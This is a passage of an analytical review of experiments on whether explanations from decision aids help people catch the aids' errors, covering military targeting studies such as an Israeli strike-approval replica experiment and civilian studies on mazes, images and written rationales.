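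In half the missions, participants saw only how much importance the aid gave each factor. In the other half, they also saw graphs showing how the aid had scored both vehicles, which conditions it had considered, and how much it added or subtracted for each. These are the results for the 64 students who saw no confidence information.

| | Less reasoning shown | More reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
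| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations correctly rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |

The results were almost the same as Chan's. The students accepted more correct recommendations and trusted the aid more, but caught no more errors. Unlike with Chan's reasons, students could have found every mistake by comparing the graph with the map. The rain symbol was missing from the graph when the aid left out rain, and the graph showed the wrong number when the aid miscalculated the effect of rain.

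They would have gained a lot by doing so. Every wrong recommendation rested on such a mistake, while only 10% of the right ones contained one, and there it did not matter. A student who spotted every mistake and rejected those recommendations would have accepted 90% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. The students actually accepted 91% of the right ones and 27% of the wrong ones.

The students' faster decisions suggest that they read the totals off the aid's graphs instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. This saves time and prevents slips when the aid is right, but it carries the aid's error into the decision when the aid is wrong. The students chose correctly in about 83% of practice missions before using the aid, and in 73% of missions where the aid was wrong, although those missions may have been harder.

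RoboLeader's short reasons could not replace a check in this way, because they named a hazard but participants still had to recall what the commander had said about it. Perhaps explanations help people catch errors when they show what to check, but not when they replace the check. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to establish this, but an experimenter could test it by giving one group the aid's totals and another group only a list of the conditions the aid used.

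### Reasons compared with confidence

The other 67 students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learnt that these words meant the aid was right 90% and 60% of the time. The labels were accurate, but these students did no better overall than those who saw none. With the fuller reasoning, both groups accepted 91% of the right recommendations and rejected 73% of the wrong ones.

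The confidence labels affected the students' decisions. With the fuller reasoning, the average student accepted 33% of wrong recommendations labelled highly confident and 25% of those labelled somewhat confident. For right recommendations, the figures were 93% and 89%. Students also took longer and felt they were working harder when the label showed lower confidence. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no significant difference in d′ between the two levels, so the labels changed how readily students accepted recommendations without helping them tell which were wrong. Because the two levels were equally common, the extra caution and the extra acceptance roughly cancelled out.

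The researchers had expected lower confidence to lead people to check the graphs and find the mistake, but they found no sign of this. Displaying both kinds of information worked no better than displaying the reasoning alone.

Confidence information did help pilots respond to aircraft icing in an older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* attributes the different result to how often the low-confidence advice was wrong. When the icing aid's confidence was low, it was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always doing the opposite, and some pilots said they did this. The Australian aid's low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so it was still more likely to be right than wrong. A targeting aid that proposes only what it rates as probable would resemble the Australian aid in this way.

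A confidence label also cannot reflect information the aid lacks. If the aid has no access to a decisive report, it may display high confidence when it is wrong, and the students' behaviour suggests that operators would then be less likely to catch the error.

### What averages across studies conceal

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that reviews and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, generally associate transparency with more accurate use of automation and no increase in time or workload. But accuracy can improve through different changes in operators' behaviour. Showing the agent's reasons raised overall accuracy from 78% to 87% in the convoy task with RoboLeader's sparse map, and from about 82% to 87% in the Australian vehicle task. The convoy gain came entirely from catching wrong suggestions, while almost all of the vehicle gain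 came from accepting right ones.

A pooled accuracy figure would count the vehicle task and the sparse-map experiment as similar successes. Pooling d′ would not separate them either, because it rose in both. A meta-analysis useful for targeting would have to pool H and F separately and account for whether the explanation could have exposed the error. Sargent and colleagues' finding that transparency also makes people depend more on automation fits the vehicle task well but the sparse-map experiment badly.

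### From planning routes to identifying targets

Checking a proposal against other data is the part of these tasks that most resembles targeting. An officer told that a building is a weapons store "because of deliveries in March" can look for later reports about deliveries, much as the convoy participants could recall a message about a bomb. This applies best to targets that analysts develop over hours or days, and only if the other data exist and the officer can access them.

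Identifying an object in an image is less like the vehicle task, which had a correct answer that anyone could calculate from the screen, given time. Comparing numbers won't settle whether a blurred shape on a lorry is a pipe or a launch tube, and an explanation that highlights the shape sends the operator back to the same ambiguous pixels. Targeting staff also rarely learn straight away whether they were right, while the Australian students received that feedback 200 times and still approved more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

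The experiments also differ from targeting in time pressure and stakes. The RoboLeader simulation paused while participants decided, and the vehicle task gave students more than twice the time they typically used. Mistakes led only to a detour or a less suitable vehicle, so these experiments cannot show how higher stakes would affect people's checking. Studies of experts in more realistic simulations, including soldiers planning movements and nuclear plant operators, have generally found that transparency improves performance, but many of those experts were supervising a system and intervening when necessary rather than judging a series of proposals.

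The aids in these experiments were also wrong a quarter or a third of the time, which gave people good reason to check. In another vehicle experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid was. Showing more of the aid's reasoning helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew its reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* repeats their explanation that people may not examine a reliable aid's reasons closely enough to validate its advice. If that holds for targeting, explanations will do least to help operators catch errors in highly reliable aids, which are the ones armed forces are most likely to field.

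## Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a replica of a real targeting interface to ask Israeli military personnel whether they would approve strikes (*Black Box Warfare*, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). Unlike the ship, convoy and vehicle experiments, this one involved decisions about whether to kill. The personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from human officers, but more detailed information removed the difference. Explanations may therefore overcome reluctance to follow an AI. It is much less clear whether they also help people catch its errors, because the reported results compare approvals by the source of the intelligence, not by whether the recommendation was right.

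### Approving strikes on an AI's word

The researchers, from Georgia Tech and the University of Haifa, reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting. They then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). That is several times as many military participants as the West Point and Australian gunner experiments had combined.

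*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description, describes an "experimental survey" in which participants assessed intelligence about targets in simulated scenarios. The intelligence came from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is responsible for its mistakes.

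*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the replica system, especially when collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property, was high. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense used in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, which means discounting guidance because it comes from an algorithm and not because of its content.

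The West Point cadets also often failed to follow correct advice, but they treated human and AI advisers much alike. The difference may be due to the stakes, since the cadets were identifying aircraft while the Israeli personnel were approving attacks. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as decisions became more serious. The larger gap at high collateral damage is consistent with this explanation.

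In the second experiment, the strike scenarios also included three points of source data, according to a commenter on the Schneier on Security post who cites the paper's page numbers. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated the gap between the groups". The abstract makes the more cautious claim that explainable features reduce algorithm aversion, which is sensible because a gap may remain even if the experiment didn't detect one.

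The same commenter also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, and that technological literacy was linked to how certain participants were of their decisions.

### How a gap can close

Shereshevsky reports the direction of the gap between AI and human sources, but not its size or which approval rate changed when it closed. For example, if personnel approved 60% of the strikes based on officers' intelligence and 50% of those based on the AI's, source data could close the gap by raising the AI figure to 60%, or by lowering the officers' figure to 50% because participants who see the evidence become more critical of their human colleagues. Shandler and colleagues describe the result as reduced algorithm aversion, which suggests that approvals of AI-based strikes rose, but the closed gap alone does not establish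 that.

If everyone in the second experiment saw the source data, the effect of that data has to be inferred by comparing two experiments with different participants, and anything else that changed between the experiments could have contributed to a difference in results. Randomly giving source data to half the participants within one experiment would avoid this problem.

Source data are also evidence about the target, whoever supplies them. As with the sensor graphs that Helldin showed to fighter pilots, people may have decided differently because they knew more about the target, without understanding the AI any better. Someone who sees only a recommendation has to judge it largely by its source, and it is reasonable to prefer a human officer, who can answer questions and take responsibility for a mistake. The source matters less once the evidence is on the screen. On this reading, the participants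 preferred a human officer because they lacked information rather than because of any particular prejudice against AI.

None of this shows whether the participants made better decisions. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions a wrong recommendation for participants to catch. Researchers can't judge whether participants were too willing to approve strikes unless they decide beforehand which strikes are justified. Dobos and colleagues did this in the Australian gunner experiment, where the correct decision was the one that humanitarian law and the rules of engagement required, so they could count mistakes as well as shots.

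In a hypothetical example, an AI proposes 100 strikes, of which 80 are justified and 20 are not. Adding source data raises the number of approvals from 50 to 60, but that increase alone doesn't show whether operators approved more justified strikes, more unjustified ones, or both.

| | No source data | Source data improve judgment | Source data raise acceptance generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved, of 80 | 46 | 58 | 54 |
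| Wrong recommendations approved, of 20 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All approvals | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| c | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

If source data improve judgment, personnel approve 12 more justified strikes and half as many wrong ones. If source data raise acceptance generally, personnel approve eight more justified strikes and two more wrong ones, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changes. Both effects reduce under-reliance, but only the second increases over-reliance. A researcher who recorded only approvals would see the same ten-point increase in both cases.

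The Israeli experiments had enough participants to tell these cases apart. Researchers could divide 2,015 people into four groups, varying whether the intelligence came from AI or humans and whether participants saw the source data, and show everyone the same wrong strike recommendation. They could then estimate how much source data changed approval of the AI's error to within about six percentage points either way, roughly half the margin in Chan's much smaller ship experiment. The recommendation would need a flaw that participants could find in the source data, such as an outdated photograph. A separate test could use a flaw that the source data did not reveal.

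### The claim of more thoughtful evaluations

Shandler and colleagues go further in their paper's abstract, writing that explainable features promote "more thoughtful evaluations of algorithmic recommendations". Shereshevsky's essay makes only the narrower claim about the gap. The closed gap gives the broader claim some support, because people who approve strikes at the same rate regardless of where the intelligence came from may be weighing the evidence itself. But they would also approve strikes at the same rate if they found three pieces of evidence reassuring and looked no further.

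Varying the quality of the source data would provide better support. Thoughtful participants should approve fewer strikes when the evidence is old or contradictory and more when it is recent and consistent. If three weak pieces of evidence raised approvals as much as three strong ones, participants would be responding to the presence of evidence rather than its quality. Another test is whether vengefulness predicted the approvals of participants who saw source data less well than those of other participants, as it should have if they were weighing evidence more carefully.

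Longer decision times would be harder to interpret. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes two experiments in which people took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a human. In one of the experiments, they also agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases. The researchers fitted models in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide. People seemed to need more evidence before either agreeing or disagreeing with the AI.

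That kind of caution differs from a high c because needing more evidence for either answer slows decisions but may also reduce mistakes. If the Israeli personnel were averse to the AI in this way, that aversion may have helped them catch errors, and a display that led them to treat the AI like a human officer could have made them less careful. This could be tested with decision times together with error rates, but not with approval rates.

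An analyst who can see an AI's inputs also cannot tell whether others are being withheld, as Clive Robinson, another commenter on the Schneier on Security post, points out. Robinson describes having worked with intelligence analysts. Missing inputs caused the aid's errors in Chan's ship experiment. According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, the benefit of explanations depends largely on whether people can use them to verify an output, and explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Three source records may let an officer verify a target if the officer can open them and compare them with other intelligence. If the officer can only read a summary of the records, it may just make the recommendation more convincing.

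### Whether fears of automation bias have outrun the evidence

Shereshevsky thinks much of the debate has started from the wrong assumption. Legal and ethical scholars, in this account, often expect people to defer to AI until human judgment is little more than a formality. They seldom offer evidence from targeting, and they overlook research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. The assumption is repeated so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone has tested it. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* reflects the concern about deference when it warns that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight.

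The complaint is largely fair about the military evidence, since neither the West Point cadets nor the Australian trainees showed much automation bias. It applies less to the wider research, which includes many experiments on automation bias as well as algorithm aversion. Participants in those experiments over-relied most when the automation was consistently accurate or when they had other tasks to do, and both conditions are plausible in a targeting cell.

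Shereshevsky reports finding "no evidence of automation bias", but a comparison between AI and human sources can support only a narrow version of that conclusion. People can trust a human source more than an AI and still let the AI's recommendation replace their own checking. Suppose that officers approve 95% of the targets proposed by colleagues and 90% of those proposed by an AI, without examining either. The comparison would show algorithm aversion, even though the officers approved most of the AI's targets without checking them.

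This also makes the Israeli results easier to reconcile with the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, whose participants deferred to a robot's random advice in most disagreements. Those participants had no human adviser. If they had, they might have deferred to that person even more often, which would have shown both overtrust and algorithm aversion in the same people.

The Israeli results count against one explanation for automation bias. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people find a hard decision easier because they can share the blame with a machine. If this were the main influence on strike approvals, the AI should have made approval easier, especially when many civilians might die, but the opposite happened. However, a human intelligence officer can also share the blame, perhaps more convincingly, because investigators can hold a person responsible. Survey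 respondents also face little real blame.

### What a survey leaves out

The replica makes the experiments more realistic than most, but the participants' decisions had no real consequences. Approving a strike killed nobody, and no commander complained if a participant rejected one. The Australian researchers distinguish their experiment from survey research because they recorded what trainees did in a simulation, but the trainees' decisions could not kill anyone either.

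Another commenter on the Schneier on Security post wonders whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. This could easily have made them more careful, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap between AI and human intelligence, since participants who assessed human intelligence also knew they were being studied. Being watched would have had to make people warier of AI in particular. That is possible, because Israel's targeting systems have attracted a lot of public criticism and participants may have thought a responsible officer ought to sound sceptical of them. The overall approval rate is therefore a poorer guide to behaviour in the field than the difference between the sources, and even that difference may be somewhat inflated.

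Officers in a targeting cell also work under pressures that survey scenarios presented one at a time do not reproduce. An Israeli officer quoted by Space War described spending 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day, and another described constant pressure from superiors to find more. Shandler and colleagues mention the reports of 20-second approvals in their paper. Those reports and their experimental findings could both be true, because people who are wary of an AI when they consider a single strike may still approve its targets quickly when a queue is waiting, and a rushed officer might treat targets from human analysts the same way.

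Familiarity may also change behaviour. Someone judging a few scenarios can rely only on a general opinion of AI, while an officer who has used a system for months has seen it succeed and fail. That experience could replace aversion with justified trust or with complacency. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this is a single study with clear limitations and calls for research into the conditions that increase or reduce reliance on AI. Time pressure, workload and experience are obvious conditions to study first.

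### When rejecting a right recommendation is not a mistake

Under-reliance means something different in strike approval than in aircraft identification. A cadet who calls an enemy aircraft friendly has made an error, but an officer who declines to attack a lawful target may not have, because humanitarian law permits attacks on military objectives without requiring them. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany emphasise this point in a separate argument. Armed forces often leave lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity to attack them all, and AI can weaken this restraint by supplying targets much faster.

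Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI that proposes 50 a day. If an explanation raised the approval rate by ten percentage points, the armed force would approve ten more strikes a year under the human-led process and about 1,800 more with the AI. The additional destruction could be enormous even if every target were lawful. Shereshevsky presents the argument about restraint as theory, not as a finding of the experiments, but it weakens the case for treating lower algorithm aversion as an improvement in itself.

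The case is weakest where expected civilian harm is high, and there the Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow the AI. Some of that reluctance may have led them to reject justified strikes. But a wrong approval also does the most damage in these decisions, and an officer can accept that the target is military and still think the attack disproportionate. Source data can confirm who is in a building, but not whether killing them justifies the expected deaths of their neighbours. If such data make officers as willing to approve the strike as they would be on a colleague's advice, the data may have resolved a doubt about identification but not the harder question of proportionality.

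Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on AI decision support. The law could presume that such a strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. These limits would apply however persuasive the system's explanation was. Shereshevsky concedes that high-value targets would be difficult to define, and that a fixed threshold could encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians.

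## Explanations that can be checked: experiments outside the military

The published accounts of the Israeli experiments don't show whether source data made personnel better at judging strikes or only more willing to approve them. Civilian experiments can separate these effects because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can recruit hundreds of people to judge them. The results suggest that explanations often make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and that explanations help people catch errors mainly when they include a quick way to check the answer.

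### Agreeing with wrong advice

Many early studies found that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people it advised. In one study, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI and 75% for people with the AI's help. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, but letting the AI decide alone would be more accurate still.

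Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was only about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the AI's answer to the logic question.

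People with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance over showing the confidence figure. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Both H and F rose, as one would expect from Wood's warning about explainable military systems.

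A pilot study with beer reviews suggests one reason. Highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer increased agreement with wrong answers more than highlighting supporting and opposing words in different colours. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a reader who sees praise highlighted in the opening sentence may stop there and miss a negative ending. A careful reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether the praise is representative, so this kind of highlighting saves them no effort.

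### The effort of checking a maze

Someone who receives a recommendation can accept it unchecked, check it, or do the task alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose among these options by weighing effort against reward. They expect an explanation to make little difference to over-reliance if checking it takes as much effort as solving the problem.

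They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online, most of whom had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so participants could check the suggestion by tracing the route instead of searching for the way out.

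The researchers varied the difficulty of the task by using mazes of 10, 25 or 50 squares a side. They varied the difficulty of the explanation by giving some participants the route as a list of directions beside the maze ("left, up, right"). In another study, they varied the reward by paying one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer.

| Comparison | Odds of accepting a wrong exit | 95% interval |
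|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation, easy mazes | 0.85 times | 0.11 to 5.4 |
| The same, medium mazes | 0.40 times | 0.12 to 1.4 |
| The same, hard mazes | 0.18 times | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions, medium mazes | 0.20 times | 0.06 to 0.57 |
| The same, hard mazes | 0.20 times | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent, hard mazes | 0.39 times | 0.23 to 0.66 |

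In hard mazes, someone who would accept half of the wrong exits without an explanation would accept about 15% with the route highlighted. These figures assume the published estimates are log-odds, as their size suggests. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes. Written directions didn't reduce over-reliance at any difficulty, presumably because following dozens of them across a maze is tedious. They didn't increase it either, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting.

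Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make the errors obvious by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, although they judged only about 45 wrong suggestions between them. Real aids can rarely mark errors this way, because software that could detect the crossing could have rejected the route.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with the AI's suggestion alone, or accept fewer credits to see an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. People therefore seem to recognise which explanations save them work.

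The evidence from easy mazes is weaker than it looks because there was almost no over-reliance to reduce, however easy or hard the explanation was to check. Among the easy mazes, the researchers had kept only those that everyone in a trial group solved unaided, and the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 50 times lower than in medium mazes.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that research on using explanations to verify AI decisions had looked only at over-reliance, which also falls when people simply reject more advice. In the hard mazes, however, the highlighted route also raised overall accuracy. Four-fifths of the suggestions were right, so simply rejecting more of them would have lowered accuracy. The route must have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

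### When a check is worth making

The maze studies suggest that an explanation helps people catch errors when it makes checking the answer easier than doing the task themselves. The check must also be worth more to them than the effort it takes, since accepting the answer unchecked takes no effort.

Four of the 16 suggestions in that study appear to have been wrong, so someone who accepted them all would lose an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the high bonus, but only a quarter of a cent at the low one. If the AI had been wrong on just one maze in 50, the average loss at the high bonus would have been one cent. People gain less from checking an aid that is rarely wrong, which may be why explanations helped Gegoff's participants reject wrong advice only when they knew the aid was unreliable.

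A wrong strike is incomparably worse than losing 50 cents, but most of the harm falls on people other than the operator. How much that harm motivates operators to check may depend on their conscience and on whether anyone investigates mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test high-stakes decisions, and they warn that people may weigh losses differently when making them.

They also use their account to reinterpret the results of Bansal and colleagues. They suggest that judging a review may have been too easy for highlights to save effort, while the arguments about logic questions may have been too hard to follow. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it by making the explanations for the same tasks easier to check.

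### Two displays for the same lorry

Suppose an aid labels a lorry as a rocket launcher, and an analyst would need to study the drone video for 40 seconds to identify it unaided. One display circles the rear of the tube on the lorry's bed, with a note that a launcher has a hinged mount there. If the picture is clear, the analyst can see within five seconds that the tube is lying loose.

Another display lists the signals behind the label with their weights: heat pattern 41%, movement 33%, nearby radio traffic 26%. The analyst can't inspect any of these signals or tell whether 41% is too much weight for a heat pattern, so they must either spend the usual 40 seconds on the video or accept the label.

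If explanations reduce overtrust by making the aid's advice easier to check, the circle should lower F and the list should not. The list might raise F if its precise figures make the aid look competent. Adding links to the heat image and the radio intercepts would help only if the analyst could interpret them faster than the video.

The circle saves no time if the lorry is so close that anyone can see what it is carrying, and it is useless if the picture is too blurred to show the mount. Even when the hinged mount is visible, it is only evidence of a launcher, whereas a route through a maze that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. The vehicle might also be a wreck or belong to the analyst's own side, which the video may not show.

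### Weights, trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested explanations much like the list of weights. They studied calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and they never told participants how well they were doing.

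Over the twelve tasks, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The published correlations imply that explanations added about 0.3 harmful switches per person and 0.1 helpful ones, but differences this small could be due to chance.

The patterns were clearer when people were compared by how transparent they thought the AI was. Those who found it more transparent made more changes of both kinds, by about the same amount, which suggests they were more willing to accept advice in general. They also trusted the AI's competence more and assigned it more responsibility for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with a larger number of harmful changes. Among people with similar trust and similar views on responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes.

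Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency has a direct benefit, but that added trust and a shift of responsibility can outweigh it. Participants rated the AI only after the tasks, however, so some may have been justifying their choices. One safeguard they recommend is reminding users that the final decision is theirs. Holbrook's robot gave participants this reminder, but they still deferred to the robot in most disagreements.

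### Difficult mazes and ambiguous pictures

Explanations helped most in the hardest mazes, but an experiment with noisy photographs gives reason to doubt that they would also help with the hardest identifications. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, asked 34 people to identify objects such as a boat, a bird or a chair in degraded images. Participants chose from four answers, saw the answer of an AI that was right on 80% of the images, and then chose again. In half the trials, a heatmap also marked the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI.

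The researchers measured participants' brain activity with electrodes to estimate how much mental effort each image demanded. When the AI was wrong, the odds that participants correctly kept their own answer were about ten times lower on high-effort images than on low-effort ones. They were not significantly better at adopting correct advice on high-effort images, so they weren't simply trusting the AI whenever an image was hard.

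The counting method may exaggerate this result. Participants who switched from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer counted as over-relying, but those who kept their own wrong answer did not count as resisting. Such cases were probably more common on difficult images, where first answers were less accurate.

Heatmaps had no significant effect on reliance at either level of effort. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues explain that a heatmap often marks a sensible area even when the AI is wrong. If the AI mistakes a dog for a cat, for example, the heatmap may correctly mark the animal.

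The mazes and photographs were difficult for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to search, but its walls are clear, so highlighting a route removes most of the work. A noisy photograph is quick to look at, but several answers remain plausible even when part of it is marked. Searching hours of clear video for a vehicle is like searching a maze, so an aid's explanations could save the operator a lot of checking. For a blurred shape on a lorry, the operator would need other evidence, such as a second camera angle, or the option of leaving the vehicle unidentified.

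### Long runs of similar decisions

Experiments on AI advice commonly give each person 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that tired or bored participants stop checking the advice, so that the experiments themselves produce some of the over-reliance they report. They asked 47 participants to identify people's occupations from 50 short biographies, with advice from an AI that was wrong one time in five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did five at a time with at least an hour between sessions.

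Over the single session, the estimated share of wrong advice that participants accepted rose from about 47% in the first five biographies to 60% in the last five, while the time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Their overall agreement with the AI's advice also rose by about ten percentage points, so they seem to have become more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

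Short sessions did not clearly solve the problem. In one analysis, people who worked in short sessions over-relied more on average than those in the single session. Over time, their over-reliance rose if they saw explanations and fell slightly if they did not, but with so few participants this may well be chance. Several complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the study less tiring. Zhang, Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that people may simply come to trust an AI as they use it, however the tasks are arranged. The experiment therefore shows that over-reliance can grow during a long session, but it does not establish the cause.

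The criticism is a good reason to discount high rates of over-reliance from such experiments when a commander weighs one strike over several days. But it makes those rates more relevant to an officer who approves dozens of targets a day, because the repetition that might distort an experiment is part of the job. A shift is also much longer than the roughly 20 minutes the biographies took. Higher stakes may keep officers alert for longer, but not necessarily for a whole shift.

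The criticism also weakens comparisons between displays less than it weakens overall rates. If people with and without explanations complete the same number of tasks, fatigue alone cannot explain a difference between them. Fatigue could still hide a benefit, because people may read explanations carefully at first and ignore them later. An armed force could check for this by inserting test cases with known answers throughout a shift and comparing how many errors operators catch in the first and last hours.

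### What pooled results measure

Across many experiments, adding explanations to AI advice improved people's performance only slightly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who saw explanations performed 0.09 standard deviations better than those who saw only the AI's advice (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). That gain would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28.

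Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, so most of the benefit came from the advice. The type of explanation, such as feature weights or similar examples, made no significant difference. But Haag did not group the explanations by how much effort they take to check, which the maze studies suggest matters more than type. Haag also measured only accuracy, which can hide opposite effects like those Bansal and colleagues found.

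Feedback may be one reason why results vary. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies collected for *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The earlier analysis, which covered 106 experiments according to MIT Sloan, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and that explanations did not change this.

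Berger and colleagues found that the typical participant completed about 30 trials in one session without learning which answers were right. In studies that provided explanations but not this feedback, people with AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone. In studies that provided both, they scored 0.30 above it, although the interval for that estimate ran from −0.18 to 0.48. The −0.31 doesn't measure the effect of explanations, because it doesn't compare people who received them with people who received the same advice without them. If an AI is much better than its user, the pair can score below the AI even when the explanation has helped.

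Feedback could plausibly teach people which explanations accompany wrong answers. But only ten of the 74 studies gave any, and none randomly assigned people to receive it, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Even with feedback after every mission, the Australian students in the vehicle task missed many errors. Berger and colleagues make a reasonable case for testing feedback. Armed forces could provide it in training by using old recommendations whose outcomes they know.

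### Explanations on request

An interface can also let people choose whether to see an explanation. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, compared explanations on request, explanations shown by default and no explanations. The researchers came from the University of Massachusetts Lowell and the defence contractor SoarTech, and DARPA supported the work. The 263 participants, civilians without medical training, chose which of two casualties to treat, then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario.

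Trust was almost the same whether the explanation was on the screen or behind a button (p = 0.82). The odds of a higher trust rating were about a third lower with no explanation than with the button, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Agreement mattered more, with the odds of a higher rating 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant.

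Removing the explanation lowered the odds of a higher rating more among people who disagreed with the decision-maker (odds ratio 0.64) than among those who agreed (about 0.90). Smith and colleagues conclude the opposite, that explanations mattered most to people who already agreed. The difference between the groups was not significant, so the study gives no good reason to think that explanations work better on one group than the other.

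The scenarios had no right answer, so the study could not measure whether explanations helped people catch errors. The published results also do not include how many people pressed the button. If people check less when checking takes more effort, even the small effort of pressing a button could discourage an operator who is hurrying through a queue. The button would also spare operators from reading reasons they do not need, and those who did press it might be trying to resolve a particular doubt. A log of button presses would let investigators see which recommendations an operator had approved without opening the evidence, although a press would not prove that the operator had read it.

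## Written justifications and faulty explanations

Language models can write plausible reasons for wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Unlike a route highlighted on a maze, these reasons seldom make a recommendation quicker to check. In two large recent experiments, people given written reasons followed an AI's advice more often but made no better decisions than people who saw only the advice. Written reasons against a recommendation have helped in some tests, mainly among people who already trusted the AI a great deal.

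### Rationales for rejecting a proposal

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment by researchers from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which runs funding challenges for social enterprises. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 proposals submitted to a global health challenge. They decided only whether each proposal was good enough for the next round, using both factual and subjective criteria. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the same recommendation with a written rationale.

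Screeners with either kind of AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 advised passing a proposal or failing it on factual grounds. When GPT-4 advised failing it on a matter of opinion, screeners with the rationale followed the advice 12 points more often than those without. The rationale seems to have been most persuasive when screeners had the least to check, since they can look up a fact in the application but not whether an idea is promising.

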